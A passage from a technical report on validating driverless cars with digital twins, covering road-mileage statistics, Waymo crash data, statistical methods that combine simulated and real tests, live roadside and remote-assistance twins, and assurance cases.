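A test that allows no deaths also rejects many good vehicles. A vehicle exactly as safe as the average has a 5% chance of passing, as intended, but one twice as safe has only a 22% chance. Even a vehicle ten times as safe fails about a quarter of the time.

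Accepting a lower confidence level shortens the test but makes it much easier for an unsafe vehicle to pass. The ISO 21448 example uses 67% confidence, at which about 102 million miles would be enough. Betschinske and colleagues note that the standard doesn't require any particular level.

### Waymo's driverless miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to data published by Waymo. If nobody had died, that distance would put the death rate below about 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is roughly the American average. The fleet has therefore only just driven far enough to test such a claim. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries and also reports less severe crashes, which are common enough to measure more precisely:

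| Crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The rate in the top row is based on about three crashes, compared with the 58 predicted from the benchmark. Even with so few crashes, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 0.03 per million miles, far below the human rate.

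The comparison depends heavily on the benchmark. The injury rate of Waymo's cars varies little between cities, from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, but the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo adjusts the benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive. It also adjusts the injury benchmark for crashes that nobody reported to the police.

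The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, made an independent comparison over about 50 million miles. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco, as ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports. In Waymo's own injury figures, San Francisco has the largest reduction of any city, at 90%. The two analyses evidently count different crashes, so a developer can't apply a single percentage from either to another city.

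Both are good evidence that these cars crash less than human drivers where they operate. Analysts object that the cars travel only on urban roads the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026), and Waymo's benchmarks leave out freeways. The evidence also became available only after release. A company preparing its first uncrewed service has no such mileage, so it needs the twin.

### Why miles from earlier software do not carry over

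A fleet's total mileage usually covers many software releases. If the latest release has driven only 20 million of those miles, all without a death, those miles alone show that its death rate is below 15 per 100 million miles, about 14 times the human average. Including the earlier miles makes this upper limit much lower, but the result is valid only if the failure rate stayed the same across releases.

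An update can invalidate that assumption. For example, engineers might make the software wait for a second detection before braking, so that the car doesn't brake for shadows. The car may then have fewer minor incidents but react later to a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van. Betschinske and colleagues warn that even small changes can significantly alter a system's behaviour.

Bayesian statistics gives engineers a formal way to use older evidence. They start with a belief about the failure rate, based on earlier releases, and update it as the new release drives. But Betschinske and colleagues found no standard method for deciding how much weight the older evidence deserves. A team that gives 250 million earlier miles full weight will have reached most of its conclusion before the new release has driven at all. The assurance case therefore needs to address how much to recheck after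 an update.

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce road testing, including Bayesian methods and field tests run in simulation. They concluded that all ten have significant gaps or weaknesses and that none can completely replace road testing. They rated simulated field testing well for its clear mathematical effect on the distance required, but poorly for readiness. They consider these ratings subjective.

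### Control variates

Simulation can make a small set of road tests more informative without replacing them. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, do this with control variates, a standard statistical technique:

1. Run n scenarios both on the road and in the twin.
2. Run k more scenarios of the same kind in the twin alone.
3. Compare the twin's average in the paired scenarios with its average in the extra ones. A difference suggests that the paired scenarios happened to be easier or harder than usual.
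4. Correct the road average for that difference.

As a formula:

estimate = road average − β × (twin's average in the pairs − twin's average in the extra runs)

In an invented example, a car keeps an average distance of 2.0 metres from other vehicles in 100 road tests. The twin gives an average of 2.5 metres for the same tests and 2.3 metres for 10,000 others. The 100 tests were apparently slightly easier than the others, by 0.2 metres in the twin, so with β = 1 the estimate falls to 1.8 metres. The twin overestimates the distance by 0.5 metres in the 100 tests, but if it does so by the same amount in all the others, the error cancels when one of its averages is subtracted from the other.

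The factor β controls how far to trust the twin. Its best value is k/(k + n) times the covariance of the real and simulated results, divided by the variance of the simulated ones. If the twin's results have nothing to do with the real ones, β is zero and the estimate is simply the road average. With the best β, the variance of the estimate is:

variance = (variance of a single road result ÷ n) × (1 − k/(k + n) × ρ²)

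Here ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results, which the team estimates from the pairs.

Luo and colleagues tested the technique on real drives and on simulations reconstructed from recordings of those drives, with the same driving software in both. They used 138 paired episodes at intersections and 781 additional simulated ones. The variance of the estimated distance to the nearest vehicle fell by 82.9%, and they calculate that road tests alone would have needed 807 episodes for the same precision.

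The formula roughly reproduces these figures. With their stated correlation of 0.995, the reduction is 781 ÷ 919 × 0.995², or 84%, which is equivalent to about 870 road episodes. The published reduction corresponds to a correlation of about 0.988. The gain shrinks quickly when the correlation is weaker:

| Correlation | Reduction in variance | Equivalent number of road episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.995 | 84% | 870 |
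| 0.9 | 69% | 443 |
| 0.5 | 21% | 175 |
| 0.3 | 8% | 149 |

Luo and colleagues measured two quantities on the road, distance to the nearest vehicle and deviation from the lane centre. Neither is a count of crashes or failures. In a reconstruction of a real drive, the positions of the other vehicles largely determine the distance to the nearest one, so a high correlation is not surprising.

Safety events may correlate less well. In another experiment, Luo and colleagues used open-loop simulations, which take less compute, to predict the results of closed-loop ones. For the share of runs in which the car came within one second of a collision, the correlation was only about 0.43. With their 565 pairs and 1,320 extra runs, the formula gives a reduction of 13%.

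Engineers can sometimes raise the correlation between simulated and real results by training a small model to predict the real result from the simulated one and from features of the scenario. In a test with a four-legged robot, this raised the correlation from 0.07 to 0.62. The pairs of simulated and real results that train the model can't also go into the estimate, so a team with few pairs may lose as much precision from the smaller sample as it gains from the higher correlation.

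### Prediction-powered inference

Control variates reduce the variance, but a team also needs a reliable confidence interval. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) points out that intervals from control variates have no guarantee in small samples, because the estimated variance may be lower than the true variance. In the paper's experiments, the intervals could become less reliable as the number of simulations grew.

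They use prediction-powered inference instead. In its simplest form, the estimate is the average of many simulated results plus a correction, which is the average difference between real and simulated results in the pairs. This is the control-variate formula with β fixed at 1. The method for calculating the interval works for any number of tests if the score has known limits, such as 0 for a pass and 1 for a failure. All the scenarios must be independent draws from the population of interest, and the team must choose at random which of them to run in reality.

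The example of 200 paired tests shows what this can do for a failure rate. The real vehicle failed 10 tests and the twin failed 14, with 4 false passes and 8 false alarms. Suppose now that the tests are a random sample of driving, and that the twin fails 6% of another 20,000 simulated tests:

| Method | Estimated failure rate | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 200 real tests alone | 5.0% | ±3.0 points |
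| Prediction-powered inference | 6% − 2% = 4.0% | ±3.4 points |
| Control variates | 4.6% | ±2.7 points |

Prediction-powered inference makes the estimate less precise here, even though the twin and the vehicle agree in 94% of tests. Its correction depends on the 12 disagreements, which add more random variation than the 10 failures behind the plain road estimate. According to Badithela and colleagues, the method improves precision only if the differences between real and simulated results vary less than the real results themselves. Control variates do slightly better because β falls to 0.4, but the 20,000 simulations add only as much precision as about 58 more real tests would.

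In tests on robot arms that pick up objects, the method used 60 paired trials with a correlation of 0.72 and 700 additional simulations to produce an interval about 14% narrower than real trials alone. Across the successful experiments, it reduced the number of physical trials needed by 20% to 25%, but it gave no reduction in a case with almost no correlation. In a run with up to 50,000 simulations, the interval stopped shrinking after about 5,000, by which point nearly all the remaining uncertainty came from the 60 pairs.

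### Betting certificates

Some real tests have no counterpart in simulation, for example because nobody recorded where the other vehicles were. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) proposes a method that does not require each real test to be paired with a simulated one. It tests each possible failure rate by betting against it.

To test the claim that a vehicle fails half of its tests, an imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and stakes some of it before each real test, at odds that would be fair if the claim were true. If the gambler stakes everything on a pass each time, each pass doubles the money, and after five passes in a row there are 32 units. If the claim were true, the chance of ever reaching 20 units would be at most 5%, so the team can reject the claim with 95% confidence. The failure rates that are not rejected this way form the interval,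 which Chen and Weng call a certificate.

In general, the gambler's money is multiplied after each test by 1 + λ(y − μ), where μ is the claimed average, y is the real result and λ is the stake. Simulators help choose the stake. Each one predicts the average result and its variance, and the method gives more weight to those whose predictions have fitted the real results so far. A poor simulator leads to poor bets, so the method rejects false claims slowly and leaves a wide interval. It can't make the interval wrongly narrow, because only real results change the amount of money.

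The guarantee also holds throughout the test, so a team may check the interval after each run and stop when it is narrow enough. Doing the same in the mileage test described above would invalidate it. The real tests must still be independent draws from one population, the score must have known limits, and the team must fix each stake before seeing the result.

In synthetic tests and trials with a humanoid, a four-legged robot and a mobile arm, Chen and Weng's intervals were on average about 52% narrower than those from the methods they used for comparison. With 10 tests or fewer, the intervals were about 10% narrower. Chen and Weng didn't test the method on cars.

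### Simulation-gap functions

Engineers can also calculate an upper limit on a simulation's error instead of correcting an average. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, calculate this limit for every state a robot can be in and every command it can receive. They start a simple mathematical model and a detailed simulator from the same state, repeat the simulator run many times because its results vary, and record the difference between the model and the simulator's average. They then fit a function that is at least as large as every recorded difference and add allowances for sampling error and for states between those tested.

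A controller designed with these limits allows for the model's errors. A simulated wheeled robot collided in 44 of 1,000 runs with an earlier method that ignored random variation, and in none of 1,000 runs with the new method. However, the new method's formal guarantee, which holds with about 96% probability, covers only the robot's average path.

Both sides of this comparison are simulated, despite the paper's title. Sangeerth and colleagues assume that the detailed simulator is close to reality and leave measurements on real systems to future work. For a car, the calculation would also require the error to change gradually from one state to the next. Gradual change is plausible for braking but not for detection, because the software may detect a pedestrian at 27 metres and miss them at 28.

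| Method | Guarantee | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Control variates (Luo and colleagues) | With the best β, variance no higher than with real tests alone; intervals are approximate in small samples | Paired tests; all scenarios are independent draws from one population |
| Prediction-powered inference (Badithela and colleagues) | The interval contains the true average with the stated probability, for any number of tests | As above, plus known limits on the score and a random choice of scenarios for real tests |
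| Betting certificates (Chen and Weng) | The same, whenever the team stops and however poor the simulator | No pairs; independent real tests from one population; known limits on the score; stakes fixed in advance |
| Simulation-gap functions (Sangeerth and colleagues) | A limit on the average difference between a model and a simulator, with a stated probability | Limited random variation; differences that change gradually; a simulator close to reality |

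### Why more simulations do not remove bias

A team might try to avoid these corrections by showing once that the twin's failure rate is close to the real one, and then relying on the twin. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, illustrate this approach with invented numbers. A vehicle has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios, a rate of 3.4%. In simulation it has 45 in 2,000 comparable scenarios, or 2.25%. The team wants to be 95% confident that the two rates are within 2 percentage points of each other.

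The two estimates differ because of sampling error in the simulation, the simulator's bias, and sampling error on the road. Running more simulations reduces only the first. The observed difference is 1.15 points, with a standard error of 0.88, and the calculated confidence is 83%, so the simulator does not qualify.

Zhao and colleagues then double the simulated scenarios to 4,000 and find 102 near misses, which raises the confidence from 83% to 91%. Most of that gain comes from the simulated rate, which happens to rise from 2.25% to 2.55%. If the rate had stayed the same, the extra 2,000 runs would have raised the confidence only to 84%, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 500 road scenarios.

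Adding 50,000 runs to the original 2,000 would make the mistake more obvious. If the rate stayed the same, the 95% interval for simulated near misses would shrink to 2.1% to 2.4%, while the interval for the road would still be 1.8% to 5.0%. The team would have a very precise estimate of the simulator's own failure rate but no new information about the road.

In the example, the team improves the simulator instead. The new version produces 58 near misses in 2,000 scenarios, which just meets the 95% requirement, and then 1,415 in 50,000. The larger run gives an interval of 2.7% to 3.0%, which still excludes the road estimate of 3.4%. The real rate may lie inside that interval, but it may also be 4% or 5%, and only more road scenarios could show which is correct.

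The 2-point tolerance can also be too loose when failures are rare. If the real failure rate were 0.1%, a simulator in which the vehicle never failed would easily meet the tolerance. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that two similar rates can come from different failures, as in the example of 200 paired tests.

### Rare and severe events

A release decision depends most on crashes that kill or seriously injure people, and a team may have no paired example of one. Without real crashes, it can't calculate the correlation between real and simulated crashes that control variates require. If 138 paired episodes include no false pass, false passes could still make up as much as 2.2% of all episodes. To show from pairs alone that false passes occur less than once in 100 million miles, the team would need about 300 million paired miles, which is more than the plain mileage test requires.

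The same limit applies to betting. If the claimed failure rate is μ, a pass can multiply the gambler's money by at most 1/(1 − μ). Reaching 20 units therefore takes about 3/μ passes in a row, however good the simulator is. For the American death rate, this is again 275 million miles. These methods reduce the number of tests needed when results vary in ways that the twin can predict, but a long run of passes has almost no variation.

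Near misses and minor crashes are more frequent than deaths, but using them to estimate deaths requires an assumption about how often one leads to the other. Waymo's data show that such assumptions can be unreliable. In the human benchmarks, about 5.6% of injury crashes are serious or fatal. Waymo's cars had roughly 180 injury crashes, so the same proportion would predict 10 serious or fatal ones, but there were about three. The numbers are small, and Waymo adjusted only the injury benchmark for unreported crashes, but the human proportion gave too high an estimate in this case and could give too low an estimate for another vehicle.

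A more promising approach splits the rate into two parts. ISO 21448 describes a version in which engineers multiply how often a dangerous situation arises by the chance that the vehicle fails in it. Suppose road data show with 95% confidence that pedestrians step out suddenly at most once in 10,000 miles. If the vehicle then passes 30,000 tests of this situation without a failure, its chance of failing in it is below 1 in 10,000, also with 95% confidence. Multiplying the two limits gives a rate of at most one collision of this kind in 100 million miles, with at least 90% confidence.

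The road part is feasible because it concerns people's behaviour and needs only ordinary driving. Staging 30,000 emergency stops on a track is impractical, so the other part has to come from the twin. If the twin produces one false pass in every 1,000 tests, the true collision rate could be ten times the calculated limit. The approach doesn't establish how often the twin gives false passes, but it narrows the question enough to investigate with paired tests near the boundary between pass and fail.

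### Unrepresentative scenarios

All three ways of estimating an average assume that the tests represent the driving the vehicle will do, but developers usually choose tests because they are difficult. Suppose night driving makes up 10% of a vehicle's miles but half of its tests, and the vehicle fails 4% of tests at night and 1% by day. The failure rate across all tests is 2.5%, but the rate in service would be 0.1 × 4% + 0.9 × 1%, or 1.3%.

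Engineers can correct for this by weighting each result by how common its scenario is on the road. They need to know those frequencies, which change with new roads, roadworks and seasons. A scenario nobody thought to include gets a weight of zero. With many variables, such as weather, traffic, road shape and lighting, suitable weights are also hard to find, and a few heavily weighted tests can dominate the estimate.

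Choosing real tests at random is even harder. A track team can stage a dummy crossing the road, but not a truck losing its load on a wet motorway bridge. If the team runs only the scenarios it can stage, it measures the twin's error in those and applies the same correction to the rest. The guarantee of prediction-powered inference then no longer holds, and this can't be detected from the calculation.

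### Correlations from ordinary driving

Even a very high correlation can be of little use for predicting collisions. In the intersection data from Luo and colleagues, the distance to the nearest vehicle varied between episodes with a standard deviation of about 12 metres, if the published figures are in metres. With a correlation of 0.995, the unexplained variation has a standard deviation of about a tenth of that, or 1.2 metres. An error of that size hardly matters when the average distance is about 10 metres, but it could easily hide a collision when the real gap is half a metre.

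The correlation may also disappear in the conditions that matter most. Suppose heavy rain makes up 1% of a vehicle's driving. The vehicle fails once in 1,000 scenarios in dry weather and once in 10 in heavy rain, while the twin, which leaves out the effect of rain on lidar, fails once in 1,000 in both. The true failure rate is then about twice the twin's. A random sample of 138 pairs has a 25% chance of containing no heavy rain, and a sample from road tests scheduled only for dry days is certain to contain none. In either case, the twin would appear accurate.

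A team can look for this problem by calculating the correlation separately for rain, darkness and narrow gaps. It can use only real tests for any group with too few pairs, but those tests may not rule out a high failure rate. For example, if the vehicle has passed all ten of its real tests in heavy rain, its failure rate in those conditions could still be as high as 26%.

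## Using a live twin while the vehicle is driving

A live twin exchanges data with a moving vehicle, and nobody has time to review its output before the vehicle or its remote operator acts on it. By contrast, engineers who use a twin to decide on a release can rerun a doubtful test or repeat it on a test track. A live twin's output can also be correct but arrive too late to prevent a collision, for example if a roadside computer reports a pedestrian behind a van when the car can no longer stop in time.

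### How old data misplace road users

At 13.9 m/s (50 km/h), a car travels 2.8 metres in 200 milliseconds. If a twin uses position data that old without correcting for the delay, it places the car that far behind its true position. This error is about 40% of the 6.9-metre margin in the pedestrian example.

The twin can remove most of this error by multiplying the car's last known speed by the age of the data and moving the car's estimated position forward by that distance. If the car began braking at 6 m/s² just as it sent the data, the remaining error is ½ × 6 × 0.2², or 0.12 metres. The car can reduce the error further because it measures how far it has travelled since it sent the data.

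Both corrections need accurate clocks. A mismatch of 100 milliseconds, which Ramdhan and colleagues accepted on their model car, would leave an error of up to 1.4 metres at 50 km/h.

The positions of other road users are harder to correct, because nobody knows what they have decided to do since the last reading. In the table, the last two columns give the error when the twin assumes that people and vehicles keep moving as before:

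| Age of data | Own car, uncorrected | Own car, corrected with motion sensors accurate to 1% | Car ahead that brakes at 8 m/s² | Pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s who stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 1.4 m | 0.01 m | 0.04 m | 0.14 m |
| 200 ms | 2.8 m | 0.03 m | 0.16 m | 0.28 m |
| 500 ms | 6.9 m | 0.07 m | 1.0 m | 0.7 m |
| 1 s | 13.9 m | 0.14 m | 4.0 m | 1.4 m |

A position error of 1.4 metres can be the difference between a pedestrian on the kerb and one in front of the car. Prediction cannot account for someone who came into view after the last reading. A live twin should therefore report the area in which each person may be, and enlarge it as the data age.

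A more detailed model may give a better prediction, but it takes longer to run. Pegurri, Habu and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Networks Before They Happen*, measured this trade-off on a street in Tokyo. Their live twin forecast the strength of the radio link between two stationary vehicles while a third drove between them. With the most detailed radio model, the total delay averaged 250 milliseconds, and the radio calculation took all but about 16 of them. The twin forecast 500 milliseconds ahead and discarded any result that came too late.

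The average error in signal strength was at most about 1 decibel. But in a simulation of the same street, shifting the moving vehicle by a few centimetres produced errors of about 20 decibels, a hundredfold difference in power, around when the vehicle blocked the radio link. The trial shows that a detailed twin can meet a half-second deadline. It is weaker evidence of how a twin would perform in traffic, because the only moving vehicle followed a planned route and the twin predicted radio links, not manoeuvres.

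### Predicting faults and warning of ODD limits

Fault prediction can tolerate the longest delays. Brake pads wear down over weeks, so a warning that arrives a minute late does no harm. But the car must detect a sudden loss of brake pressure with its own onboard systems. *Security and Trust Considerations for Digital Twin Technology* (Voas, Mell and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), mentions a twin that monitors a running car engine and reports faults, but only as an example of a possible use. Live monitoring exists, but the mapping study by Prikler and Wotawa suggests that fault prediction for driverless cars is still mostly a proposal.

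Another use of a twin, so far only proposed, is to warn a car that it is approaching a limit of its operational design domain (ODD), such as heavy rain. If the rain is 500 metres ahead, a car at 50 km/h has 36 seconds to slow down or choose another route, so a delay of a few seconds is acceptable. Gaps in the data are more dangerous. Fog may form after the last car has passed and reported clear air, so the car must still be able to recognise by itself that it has reached the limit.

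### Seeing hidden traffic from the roadside

Roadside twins, which are now being tested, use sensors beside the road to track vehicles and people, and merge the results into one picture that includes areas hidden from a car's own sensors. According to *SGTA* (2026), the Providentia project showed that this works at motorway scale on Germany's A9 test field, and later extended it to urban junctions. Letting the result control a car is a bigger step than tracking traffic in real time.

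Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Roadside Units Enhance Intersection Safety?*, took that further step on a university campus in Tokyo. A roadside lidar watches a junction with a blind spot. When a car comes within 25 metres and has a working connection, the roadside computer takes over from the car's own driving software and sends it steering and speed commands. The researchers measured four delays:

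| Stage | Delay | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Roadside perception | 28.8 ms | 0.4 m |
| Radio link, one way | 8.5 ms | 0.1 m |
| Decision | 42 ms | 0.6 m |
| Response of the car | 100 ms | 1.4 m |
| Total | 179 ms | 2.5 m |

The total is within the 100 to 200 milliseconds that Humnabadkar and colleagues allow for safe driving decisions. More than half of the total is the car's own response time, which an on-board decision would also need. But these are typical values, measured after the Wi-Fi connection was established. A car at 50 km/h needs about 23 metres to stop. If it is still waiting for a connection at 25 metres, it has less than 0.2 seconds to spare, so its own software must already be prepared to stop.

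In the trial, the car stopped 8.5 metres from a pedestrian on average, compared with 3.2 metres when its own software did the planning. It also passed the junction in 12.1 seconds instead of 15.2. Both versions received the roadside view and detected the pedestrian, so the improvement came from the different control software. The trial therefore did not measure the benefit of seeing into the blind spot. One car was real and the other was virtual. The researchers also simulated 2,000 passages at three Japanese junctions, but with a fixed delay of 50 milliseconds that covered only transmission and decision-making.

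Other work on shared perception is at an earlier stage. *A Deployed Hybrid Vehicle-in-the-Loop Platform for Validating Cooperative Perception* (2026) describes three real vehicles on a test track whose messages fed a live twin. Its accuracy figures come from the simulated version with artificial position errors, and the paper calls the demonstration a proof of concept. *Latency-Aware Digital Twin-Assisted Cooperative Perception for Autonomous Vehicles* (Uwizeyimana, Sarker and Fapojuwo, 2026) uses a twin to estimate the current state of traffic between messages. This halved the communication overhead, but has been shown only in simulation.

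### Supporting remote assistance

Remote assistance is already in use. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), Waymo has about 70 agents on duty at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis, or about one agent for every 43 cars. Agents work with live data from the vehicle. Motional's agents, for example, see data from its exterior cameras and sensors and the plan it proposes. A twin could also show agents where everything probably is now instead of where it was when the data left the car, but this is still only a proposal.

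Measured delays are available for remote assistance. Waymo gives a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to those abroad. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, based on an inquiry to seven American companies, found average delays from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. The worst cases were 333 milliseconds at Zoox and 500 at May Mobility. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures, and none of the seven disclosed how often agents intervene. The senator's office found research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but no study or federal standard that sets a limit for remote assistance. It has announced a bill to set such a limit.

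When an agent advises a car, network delay matters less than the time the agent needs to think. A car at 50 km/h travels 3.5 metres in 250 milliseconds but 69 metres in the five seconds an agent might take to study a scene and reply. Waymo says its agents are not there to help avoid collisions, and Motional's agents usually assist cars that are stationary or moving very slowly. Even then, the scene can change before the advice arrives, so the car has to check the advice against what its sensors detect at that moment.

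### Checking planned manoeuvres

A twin could simulate a manoeuvre before the car carries it out, or check continuously that the car obeys safety rules. So far, researchers have shown this mainly in simulation. In *Safety Analysis of Automated Driving Platforms Using Digital Twin Simulation*, Awaad, Elged and colleagues connected a monitoring program to the Apollo driving software in CARLA to check the distance to the car ahead, the speed limit and collisions. The program found no violations in 135 seconds of normal driving. When the researchers altered Apollo's code to double the speed limit, the program recorded 227 violations in 120 seconds.

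These checks detect a violation once it has begun, whereas a check on a planned manoeuvre must finish before the car commits to it. Delay also increases the safe distance between cars. The distance rule assumes that the car behind accelerates at 5.4 m/s² during its response time and then brakes at 2.9 m/s², while the car ahead brakes at 9.8 m/s². With both cars at 50 km/h and the study's response time of 0.01 seconds, the safe distance is about 24 metres. If running the check in a remote twin adds 0.2 seconds to the response time, the distance rises to about 32 metres.

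*Digital Twins for Trust Building in Autonomous Drones through Dynamic Safety Evaluation* (Iqbal, Buhnova and Cioroaica, 2023) proposes a different check, in which one drone gives another a twin that describes its intended actions, and the second drone compares these with what the first actually does. The same comparison could reveal a faulty car in shared traffic, but the proof of concept involved only two drones.

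### Requirements for a live twin

The requirements for a live twin depend on its use. For a roadside warning to a car at 50 km/h, they might look like this, with illustrative numbers:

| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Timestamp | Every message carries the time of the sensor reading, not of sending; clocks agree to within 10 ms, or 0.14 m of travel |
| Uncertainty | The message gives the area in which each road user may be, and marks the areas that the sensors can't see |
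| Maximum age | The car discards data older than 300 ms, in which a pedestrian can walk 0.4 m |
| Lost data | Numbered messages arrive every 100 ms; after three missing messages, or 4.2 m of travel, the car treats the link as lost |
| Inconsistent data | The car compares positions for objects that both it and the twin can detect, and rejects the message if they differ too much |
| Response on board | Without the twin, the car can slow down or stop safely using its own sensors |
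| Limits on commands | The twin may request a lower speed or a gentle stop, but may not release the brakes or override collision avoidance |

A timestamp added when the message is sent would not account for processing time. The message must also distinguish "nobody is there" from "the sensor can't see there", because a car that takes a missing warning to mean the road is clear will drive faster when the roadside sensor has failed.

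Companies already apply some of these rules to remote assistance. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), sent to a senator, states that Aurora's driverless trucks must stay safe if a remote specialist doesn't reply, for example by pulling off the freeway. In letters to the same senator, May Mobility reports that its system blocks expired commands, and Motional reports that its cars move to a safe position and stop if the connection fails during a session. These are the companies' own descriptions and don't include test results.

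### Advice, caution and permission

The evidence a live twin needs depends mainly on how much authority it has over the car:

| Authority | What the twin can do | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Give information that the car or an operator may reject | Tests in which the advice is wrong, late or missing and the car still drives safely |
| Caution only | Make the car slow down, keep a larger gap or stop | The same tests, plus the rate of false warnings and proof that the car slows and stops safely |
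| Permission | Let the car do something it would not do on its own | All of the above, plus the rate at which the twin wrongly reports that a manoeuvre is safe, including in rare conditions |

An incident in Austin, Texas, shows how a remote agent's advice can become permission to proceed. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. It sent a query to a remote agent in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car passed the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the American accident investigator, does not give a cause.

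Waymo describes its agents' input as advice that the car can reject, but in this case the car had already made the right decision, then resumed driving after an agent gave it a wrong answer. An assessor should therefore test on a track how the car responds to wrong answers, rather than rely on the company's description.

Permission to drive faster is also hard to withdraw. Suppose a car would normally pass a parked van at 30 km/h, but a roadside twin reports that nobody is behind the van, so the car continues at 50 km/h. If the link fails, the car needs 1.9 seconds and 21 metres to slow to 30 km/h at a comfortable 3 m/s². A pedestrian can walk 2.6 metres in that time. The twin's report would have to remain true for almost two seconds after the last reading, which no sensor can guarantee. The team would also need about 30,000 tests with someone behind the van, without a single miss, to show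 with 95% confidence that the twin misses fewer than one in 10,000 hidden pedestrians.

Some developers allow remote control but limit the speed. Tesla's operators may drive a car directly as a last resort, starting from a standstill and at no more than 10 mph (16 km/h). At that speed, a delay of 300 milliseconds means the car travels about 1.3 metres before a command takes effect. The Tokyo system gives more authority to the roadside computer, which steers the car through the junction. One campus trial is far too little evidence to justify doing this on public roads.

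### Why a cautious twin is not safe by default

Even a twin that can only make a car more careful needs substantial evidence that it is safe, because a needless stop can cause a crash. Suppose a car at 50 km/h brakes at 6 m/s² because of a false warning, and a human driver follows one second behind. If that driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then also brakes at 6 m/s², they hit the car at more than 30 km/h. If the twin can request no more than 2 m/s², the same driver, reacting and braking in the same way, stops in time.

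Where the car stops matters too. Waymo has developed a tool for moving a stopped car from a fast lane onto the shoulder at 2 mph, but by February 2026 had used it only in training. Tesla says its remote control lets operators move a car out of a dangerous position without waiting for staff to arrive. The twin should therefore request a stop and let the car choose the place, since only the car has current information about the traffic around it.

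Rare false warnings also add up across a fleet. If a twin gives one false warning in every 1,000 junctions and each car passes 200 junctions a day, a fleet of 3,000 cars will slow or stop unnecessarily 600 times a day. A shared twin could stop every car on a street at once, blocking an ambulance.

Engineers can justify using a live twin to make a car more cautious much more easily than using it to permit less caution, because they can measure false warnings in ordinary driving, whereas missed pedestrians are rare and dangerous to test. This advantage disappears if developers let the car drive less cautiously because they expect the twin to warn it. For example, if the car passes parked vans faster because no warning has arrived, the absence of a warning serves as permission.

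### Tampering and corrupted fleet data

An attacker who controls a live twin can access both the data and the controls. Voas and colleagues warn that the attacker could send commands to the real object while showing its operator a false picture. For example, a remote agent might see a clear junction while the car is waiting in front of a pedestrian, and approve a manoeuvre believing it is safe. A compromised twin can also pass bad data to other twins connected to it.

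NIST's report recommends public, well-tested encryption, strong authentication of users, and separate checks that nobody has altered a message. It also recommends a "zero trust" design, in which every part protects itself against all the others. The report covers digital twins in general and doesn't set limits or tests for vehicles. May Mobility requires certificates from both ends of a connection, and Tesla's operators must use a hardware key. Aurora's remote link can't control steering, braking or acceleration, so someone who breaks into it can't drive the truck.

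Encryption and signatures show who sent a message, but not whether it is true. An attacker could record a genuine "junction clear" message and send it again a minute later. The car can reject it by its timestamp and message number, provided the attacker can't also change the car's clock. A roadside lidar with a shifted mount will send properly signed messages with wrong positions, and the error can be found only by comparing them with data from other sensors.

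Fleet data can be wrong even without an attack. For example, a car with a faulty camera might report that a temporary stop sign is gone, causing the shared twin to remove it for every other car. Voas and colleagues suggest checking data from another twin before accepting it, and comparing the results of independently built twins. Comparing two cars that run the same software would not provide an independent check.

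The operator could add a hazard to the shared data after a single report but require independent confirmation before removing one. An attacker could exploit that rule by reporting false hazards to stop the fleet, so the operator also needs to limit how many cars one unconfirmed report can affect. If the operator keeps earlier versions of the data and records the source of each change, it can undo a bad update and find the cars that used it.

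## Writing the assurance case and keeping it valid after changes

The assurance case for the twin explains why the test results in a driverless car's approval file, which may number in the thousands, justify a decision. It breaks one claim about the twin into smaller claims, until each is narrow enough for a measurement or a document to support it. An assessor who disagrees can then point to one claim and ask for better evidence, instead of having to accept or reject the whole file.

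In *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) build an assurance case for a digital twin of British airspace. The case has a goal claim, with context that defines its terms. Under this claim, they group smaller claims into lines of argument called strategies and support each claim with evidence. They also record and justify each assumption. For example, a road team might assume that a foam dummy reflects lidar light as a person does, and justify this with measurements of both.

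### A worked case for one release decision

The invented assurance case below covers the pedestrian crossings from the earlier requirements. Its top claim is that the twin is fit to support the decision to release version 8 of the driving software for uncrewed driving past the crossings on one route, at up to 50 km/h, in dry daylight, with pedestrians visible from at least 30 metres.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Strongest doubt |
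|---|---|---|
| Scope: the twin's validated conditions include every condition in which the decision relies on it | Survey of speeds, slopes, surfaces and sight lines at each crossing; software that marks other runs invalid | The survey took place in May, and a hedge may hide pedestrians by August |
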